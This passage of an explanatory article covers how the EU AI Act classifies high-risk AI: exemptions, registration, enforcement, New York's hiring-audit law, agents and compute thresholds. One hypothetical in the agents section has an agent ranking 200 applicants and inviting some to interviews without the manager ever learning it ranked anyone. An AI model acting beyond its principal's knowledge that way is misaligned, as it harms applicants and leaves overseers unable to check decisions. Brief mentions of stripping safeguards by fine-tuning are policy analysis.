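| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
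| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

The condition on past decisions also requires that the system not replace or influence the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter again. In the Commission's view, that person must consider the evidence behind the first decision as well as the system's output.

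The exemption doesn't apply to the product-safety route or to any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from the result. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and container number doesn't profile people, because it evaluates goods.

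The people profiled don't have to be the people the decision is about. The European Commission describes a system that looks for deviations in a company's hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The system could meet the condition on past decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

That example is hard to reconcile with one in a recital to the Act, which lists a system that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading as one that could be exempt. But a report that one teacher marks more harshly than her colleagues is information about her performance at work. One assessor could call this profiling, and another could reply that the system examines grades and leaves any judgement of the teacher to the school. Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025), in *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, had warned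 the Commission about undefined terms in the high-risk criteria and contradictions in how the criteria interact with data-protection law, from which the Act borrows its definition of profiling.

The Commission reads the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke therefore warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

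#### Documentation and registration

A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system or putting it into service, and must show the document to an authority on request. Under the draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone.

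The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in the 2026 amendment, and KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, had called for the same. The European Union kept the requirement, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry.

| Information in the register | Before the amendment | Now |
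| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, system name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Condition relied on | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Short summary of the reasons | Yes | No |
| Member states where the system is available | Yes | No |

Statewatch's *Annex II* contains the earlier list, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* contains the current one. A journalist or rival company will be able to see that a provider regards its system as "preparatory", but not why. The provider still keeps the reasons on file, and an authority can ask for them. An authority will also have to find out for itself whether anybody sells the system in its country.

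A provider that decides its product isn't an Annex III use has no such duty to document or register. A company with a borderline product can therefore attract less attention by denying that its use is on the list than by claiming the exemption. Companies that deny their use is listed won't appear in the register, whether or not they are right.

#### What happens if an authority disagrees

According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an exempted system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority orders the provider to comply by a set deadline. The provider is subject to a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements.

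If a company with an arguable case claims the exemption and the authority later accepts that this was an honest mistake, Article 80 provides for no fine as long as the company corrects it on time. The company then pays only the cost of compliance, and pays it later. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, its expected cost is 30 per cent of the cost of complying at once. On money alone, claiming the exemption is therefore cheaper unless detection is certain.

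An authority might still argue that the provider broke its ordinary high-risk duties before the correction and fine it under the general rules. The provider would have a reasonable defense, since Article 80 singles out intentional circumvention. It could also face a separate fine for giving an authority misleading information, but only in reply to a request, so a false answer typed into a private online checker doesn't count.

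### Loophole or sensible filter

During the 2023 negotiations, civil-society groups called an earlier version of the exemption a loophole because it let companies decide that the duties did not apply to them. The calculation above supports their objection, since a wrong but arguable answer may cost a provider nothing extra.

The argument for a filter is that Annex III describes uses broadly enough to catch trivial software. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that converts scanned visa documents into text, puts them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. Requiring its maker to spend €216,000 or more on compliance would do little for visa applicants. Some filter is necessary unless lawmakers can describe every harmless tool in advance.

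However, even simple tools can affect people. The Commission thinks a system that detects incomplete forms and has them returned to the applicant could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. If it wrongly flagged a complete form shortly before a deadline, the applicant might lose a place or a benefit. An official who sees only the rejected form might not notice the mistake.

The profiling rule addresses much of the criticism. It keeps CV rankers, credit scorers and similar systems in the high-risk tier however their providers describe the task, as long as the providers admit that the systems evaluate people. The remaining weakness is more the lack of a check on the provider's description than the wording of the exemption. Abolishing Article 6(3) would not fix that, because a provider could still claim that its system falls outside Annex III.

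### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. It has required independent bias audits since 5 July 2023, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring must have it audited, publish the results and notify applicants.

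The employer decides whether its tool is covered. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it override human conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the top twenty CVs could say that their judgement counts for more than the tool's output. US agencies face a similar question when they decide whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, but a private employer that answers no under the city's law avoids paying for an audit.

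In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

The other 373 employers, for which the students found no audit, had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have given its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have posted audits that the students didn't find. Any remaining employers were in violation. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because an employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". On their evidence alone, anywhere from none to all 373 of these employers could have wrongly failed to publish an audit.

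The published audits were probably not typical either. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, the usual rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the good results. An employer with a bad audit has a reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool. But fair tools would produce the same published figures, so telling the two explanations apart would require the audits that employers did not publish.

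In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The word "potential" matters because the auditors faced the same problem as the students. If only five of the 17 were real violations, the city still missed at least four of them, and if all 17 were real, it found at most about 6 per cent.

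The New York evidence suggests that an authority can have a low chance of detection even when it checks. A European authority that did no better would be far below the 42 to 52 per cent chance needed to deter the small company in the earlier calculation. However, the evidence doesn't measure how many employers misreport on purpose, and New York has no comparison group whose tools an authority classified in advance.

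### Remedies

Attaching evidence to answers works best against lies. A provider that denies profiling could submit a list of the data its system uses, a sample of its output and the instructions it gives to customers. To lie, it would then have to falsify several documents, and an engineer or customer might notice a contradiction. Evidence does little to stop a provider from interpreting a question in its own favour, because the documents can still be accurate, but it lets a second assessor reach an independent view.

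Public registers let more people check how providers classify their systems. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up exempted systems before buying them, and a deployer knows better than any authority how it will use the product. But it also benefits from the lower tier, so it has little reason to complain. Rival providers that paid to comply have a stronger motive, as do people whom a system rejects, if they learn that it exists. The deleted summary of reasons would have been most useful to these outsiders, and restoring it would add almost no work for providers, who must write down their reasons anyway.

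An authority can estimate how common misclassification is by auditing systems at random. If it examined 300 randomly chosen exempted systems and found 30 in the wrong tier, the true share would probably be between 7 and 14 per cent. Article 80 allows "appropriate checks" that draw on the database, although a formal evaluation requires a specific reason for suspicion. To find providers that never registered, an authority would have to take a second sample from product catalogues or company lists.

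Random audits deter large companies much more easily than small ones. A chance of detection just above 1 per cent is enough to deter a large company facing a €30 million fine. To reach the 50 per cent needed to deter the small company, an authority that always recognised an error would have to audit about 13 per cent of such companies every year for five years. Cheaper compliance would also reduce the temptation to misreport. If the small company's compliance cost fell to €50,000 and the maximum fine stayed at €300,000, its break-even chance of detection would drop to 14 per cent.

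An official ruling would be more useful than an audit for companies that honestly don't know which tier their system belongs in. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets a company ask the science ministry to confirm whether its AI is "high-impact", the law's upper tier. If the ministry published its answers, it could also create the precedents that AI classification lacks. But companies that expect to be placed in the upper tier can choose not to ask, and a ruling may be wrong if the company describes its system inaccurately. The EU's nearest equivalent is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment that the appliedAI Institute for Europe describes as suitable for products whose regulatory status is uncertain. Under the amended EU AI Act, every member state must have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027, four months before the Annex III duties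 begin.

Having an outside body assign the tier would take the decision away from the company that gains from a lower one. If the company chose and paid that body, though, the body would have its own reason to be lenient. Outside assessors can also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that New York City's rules largely let auditors decide how they gain access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Classifying every AI product in Europe this way would be expensive, and most of the money would go on spam filters and other harmless software. A narrower rule could require an outside opinion only from providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption, with the authority assigning the assessor. Lawmakers would then also have to make providers document why they think a borderline product isn't on the Annex III list. Otherwise,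 more providers would skip the exemption and simply say that their product isn't on the list.

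## General-purpose models and agents

The AI Act assigns the high-risk tier by intended purpose, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines the provider must assess that purpose before putting the system on the market. This is easy for a single-purpose product such as a CV ranker. But a general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot an office buys to help with any written work, has no particular use when the provider supplies it. Audits and second opinions can correct a wrong answer about what a product is for, but they can't help if nobody has decided its use yet.

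### One assistant on two days

Suppose a furniture retailer in Ghent buys such an assistant. On Monday, a sales manager uses it to draft emails to customers. On Tuesday, a personnel officer pastes in 200 CVs and asks it to rank the best twenty. The software has not changed, but recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares nine kinds of AI agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human involvement. Most agents share one design, a language model that can operate other software. Yet an agent that manages email is subject mainly to transparency and data-protection rules, while one that screens CVs is high-risk, whatever its provider calls it. The paper attributes the difference to the agent's domain, the actions it takes in other systems, and the people whose rights those actions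 affect.

A form that the vendor completed at launch would have missed the change.

| Question | Vendor's answer at launch | Answer for Tuesday's use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the purpose? | Drafting and summarising text | Choosing whom to interview |
| Is the use listed in Annex III? | No | Yes, recruitment |
| Does the system profile people? | No | Yes |
| Whom does the output affect? | The user and the text's readers | 200 applicants |
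| Which duties apply? | Transparency | High-risk |

A questionnaire describes an AI system only as it was on the day the vendor completed it, even if the vendor answered honestly and a second assessor would have agreed with every answer that day.

It is also unclear who would notice the change. The personnel officer knows the task but may never have heard of Annex III, and the retailer's lawyer, who may know Annex III, doesn't see the request. The vendor could detect CVs automatically but may have promised not to inspect its customers' data.

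### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The European Commission's draft confirms that this applies to general-purpose systems. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

Whether Tuesday's request counts as a change of purpose is debatable. The better reading is that a company changes the purpose when it puts the assistant to a listed use. One could argue that an employee can't change the purpose by typing a question, since the provider specifies it, but then the rule would hardly ever apply to deployers, who rarely rewrite a vendor's instructions. It is still unclear whether one afternoon's experiment is enough, or whether the retailer is responsible if the officer broke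 company policy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

If the retailer becomes the provider, it needs technical documentation, a risk-management system and a conformity assessment for software it didn't build. The European Union's July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

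A vendor that excludes recruitment can therefore keep its assistant out of the high-risk tier and avoid having to help a customer that ignores the exclusion. The retailer would then have duties it probably can't meet, so it would be sensible to stop ranking applicants. This is a reasonable result if somebody at the retailer knows about the rule. Otherwise, an untested system ranks the applicants, and nobody thinks it is their job to test it.

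### The Commission's rule for general-purpose systems

The European Commission's draft of May 2026 treats a general-purpose system as high-risk by default. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of its intended purpose, especially when the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all relevant documents, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation.

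Four invented assistants, all running on the same model, illustrate the rule.

| Terms of service | Sales material | Likely result under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exclusions | "For any task" | High-risk |
| Exclude all high-risk uses | Shows a recruiter shortlisting applicants | High-risk |
| Exclude recruitment only | "For any other task" | High-risk, because other listed uses remain |
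| Exclude all high-risk uses | Shows emails and meeting notes | Not high-risk |

The case for this rule is that, without it, a company that sold its product "for everything" could claim to have no listed purpose and so avoid the high-risk duties that apply to a company selling the same product "for recruitment". The rule also puts the duties on the company that knows most about the software, unless that company is willing to give up high-risk customers. It also gives assessors shared evidence to check, since they can read the same contracts and brochures.

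Assessors may reach different conclusions about the same system. For example, if a vendor's terms exclude recruitment but one of the 300 templates on its help page is called "compare candidates", one assessor may see the template as an oversight and another as promotion of a high-risk use.

A provider could also object that the Commission stretches the definition of intended purpose. The draft distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but uses foreseeability to decide what the provider intended. The Commission's best reply is that a vendor who advertises an assistant for any task has specified a very wide use, which includes ranking CVs.

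A more practical objection is that the tier depends on the vendor's wording, while the actual use may be the same. Customers of all four vendors in the table can paste in 200 CVs. If the fourth vendor's software ranks them as readily as the others', the careful wording of its brochure does not protect the applicants. A customer of the first vendor who only writes emails is still using a high-risk system. Since an exclusion costs far less than compliance, most vendors of office assistants will probably add one.

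The strength of this objection depends on how often customers ignore exclusions. Some evidence shows that language models are already used in areas covered by Annex III. Nannini and colleagues cite a mapping of AI in criminal justice in England and Wales, which found 61 tools across 45 police forces. About a third use language models, mostly to summarise, transcribe or find information. But these tasks aren't necessarily high-risk uses, and the figures don't show what the suppliers' terms exclude.

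Vendors that host their assistants could measure how often they are used for high-risk tasks by having software count the requests to rank applicants or score borrowers. Even if only 0.5 per cent of a million office sessions involved ranking applicants, 5,000 sessions would run without the safeguards for high-risk systems.

An exclusion is more convincing if the software enforces it. Nannini and colleagues suggest that companies selling a platform for building agents either restrict its purpose by contract and by technical means, or design it for the strictest tier they can foresee. An authority could test a technical restriction by sending the assistant a hundred differently worded sets of CVs and counting how many it ranks.

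### Agents that choose their own tasks

In the Ghent example, a person decided to rank the applicants, but an agent may rank them without anyone having made that decision. If the manager writes "fill the vacancy in accounts", the agent may search the company's mailbox, find 200 applications, rank them and invite the top five to interviews, without the manager ever learning that it ranked anyone.

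*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits such systems badly. Its rules assume that a provider can identify a system's risks when it goes on sale, but an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can use and what permissions it has. A deployer can raise the risk without changing the agent's tier, for example by connecting it to a payroll system. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the Commission's draft rule on general-purpose systems because it had been unclear whether authorities could look beyond the provider's stated intention.

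An experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which had its Claude model run a small office shop, illustrates why setting matters. The first attempt lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a shop like this isn't an Annex III use, so the tier would have been the same in both places. But an assessor who had watched the agent only in Anthropic's offices would have overestimated how well it would do at the newspaper.

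Nannini and colleagues have more confidence in the Act's basic approach. They point out that lawmakers deliberately regulated AI systems by function rather than design, and that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system. They say a provider should start by fully listing what the agent does in other systems, what data it handles, what it connects to and whom it affects. This works well for an agent sold to recruiters, because the provider can list most of the agent's actions in advance. It helps much less with an agent that can operate any website, and Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism is stronger in that case.

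Both papers recognise that an agent can change after launch. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues see no clear boundary between such a modification and the adaptive behaviour a provider expects. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

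They also sketch a way to classify individual actions while the agent runs. The provider would build a hierarchy with four levels. In the Ghent case, these could be employment, recruitment, shortlisting and "rank these 200 CVs". Each action would inherit the legal labels of the levels above it. If the agent proposed ranking the CVs, the software would find the high-risk label and could require a person's approval.

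This could catch Tuesday's change at the right moment, which a form completed at launch can't do. But the software would have to recognise that "find the strongest people in this folder" means shortlisting. It could make the same mistakes as an LLM classifier, and if it missed a match, nobody would be asked.

### Scoring access instead of purpose

Some schemes classify an agent by what it can access and do, rather than by its purpose. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) presents one for organisations that build their own agents. The assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, which cover human supervision, access to systems and data, memory, control over other agents, and the scale and reversibility of possible harm.

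| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or outside systems |
| Reversibility | Can undo everything | Can undo part | Irreversible or cascading effects |

A score of 3 on any dimension makes the agent high-risk, so low scores elsewhere can't cancel out a serious danger. The agent is also high-risk if it acts with full autonomy while the user only watches. Otherwise, a 2 on any dimension makes it medium-risk. The formula also uses the average score, but the average never changes the result when all twelve dimensions apply, because an agent with all 1s averages 1 and any higher score already determines the tier.

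Many of these questions are easier to answer consistently than questions about purpose. For example, an administrator can check in the settings whether an agent may send email or only read it. But the scheme measures something different from the AI Act. If the Ghent assistant has the same permissions on both days, most of its scores will be the same. Its tier might rise on Tuesday if the assessor treats CVs as "regulated" data, but the assistant's effect on somebody's chance of a job would not raise it.

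Liu and colleagues demonstrate their scheme on seven typical agent profiles, which they scored themselves. Four came out high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. They don't report any test in which different people scored the same agent, though they acknowledge that users may interpret the scale differently. They also note that a score describes an agent at one point in time, and they recommend reassessment when its tools, abilities or setting change.

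Assessors could easily disagree about one of these scores. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, but they give their example agent a 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. A second assessor could reasonably choose 3, which would move the agent from medium to high risk.

Under the single-3 rule, one such disagreement can change an agent's tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but each assessor has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving one by mistake on each dimension. An assessor will then wrongly call the agent high-risk about 46 per cent of the time, and two assessors will disagree on the tier about half the time. Real mistakes are probably less independent, but the rule still needs precise definitions.

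### A separate tier for the most capable models

The assistant in Ghent is an AI system built on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and support many products. The European Parliament's research service says the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model can therefore be in the Act's upper tier for models whether customers use it to write emails or to rank applicants.

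That upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models, test them against deliberate attacks, protect them from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

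Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. Engineers can estimate the number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta published the parameter and token counts for its Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024 but are convenient for comparison.

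| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed systemic risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The smaller model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the line.

#### How a provider can contest the tier

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

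The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, test performance and number of users. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, considers that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new, detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

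The number therefore establishes only a presumption. To decide whether a model is an exception, the Commission has to judge its capabilities and likely effects, and reasonable people can disagree about both.

#### Agreement on a number

Two engineers with the same training records should calculate nearly the same figure, so the compute threshold gives much more consistent results than a question about "significant harm". They could still disagree when a model is near the threshold, because the Act counts all computation that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If the main training run took 9 × 10^24 operations and generating synthetic data took another 2 × 10^24, an engineer who left out the second figure would put the model in the wrong tier.

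Outsiders usually lack the records needed to check providers' claims. Uuk's November 2026 newsletter summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Providers have less room to interpret the compute threshold in their favour than "intended purpose", but they could still report a false number.

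#### Whether compute tracks risk

The case for using training compute to assign models to risk tiers is that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training begins. Tests for dangerous abilities can only be run once a model exists, and they may miss abilities the testers failed to draw out.

The relationship between compute and ability weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as the larger Llama would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two, which is well below the threshold. As developers train ever larger models, the threshold will also capture some that are far from the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it would have to keep doing so.

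Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after release. Gardhouse and colleagues cite March 2026 work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that AI succeeded at more cyberattack tasks when testers gave it a larger budget for each attempt. Better tools and wider permissions can raise the risk further. A voluntary code of practice partly addresses this by asking model providers to test their models with tools, as part of an agent. But the systemic-risk duties apply only to providers whose models are already in the upper tier.

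Modified models raise a similar problem. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the larger Llama. A company might remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute, and the result could be much more dangerous than a model retrained at great expense to improve its Dutch. Critics call the threshold both too broad and too narrow, and it isn't binding on courts.

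Assessors can agree on whether a model exceeds the compute threshold and still misjudge its risk. The threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe.

### Use, capability or both

Supporters of classifying by use argue that harm comes from what people do with a system. The applicants in Ghent need protection because the retailer is ranking them, whether it uses the latest language model or a program from 2015. A list of uses also lets lawmakers leave the sales manager's emails alone. They don't have to rewrite the list whenever developers find a new way to build AI, which is why Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's focus on function.

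Supporters of classifying by capability argue that the worst dangers can arise whatever a system's stated purpose. The groups behind the open letter point to recent models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to incidents in which AI systems attacked European computer systems. No provider would list such an attack as an intended purpose, so a classification based on intended purpose would miss it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes supervision more manageable. California and New York take a related approach by basing duties on characteristics of the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids some of the difficulty of classifying a system, but that both states' laws cover only large developers and may miss a powerful agent from a small firm.

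The EU regulates both general-purpose models and their uses, and the argument for combining the two is that different companies control different risks. A model's developer can stop it from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than customers can by each adding their own filter. But the developer can't know that a furniture retailer is using the model to rank job applicants. The 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images combines the two approaches, because a system can fall under it through either its purpose or its foreseeable output.

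Gardhouse and colleagues would add the agent's surroundings, because neither test covers them well. The companies that supply an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. If the agent is high-risk, the Act relies mainly on contracts to make these companies share information with the agent's provider.
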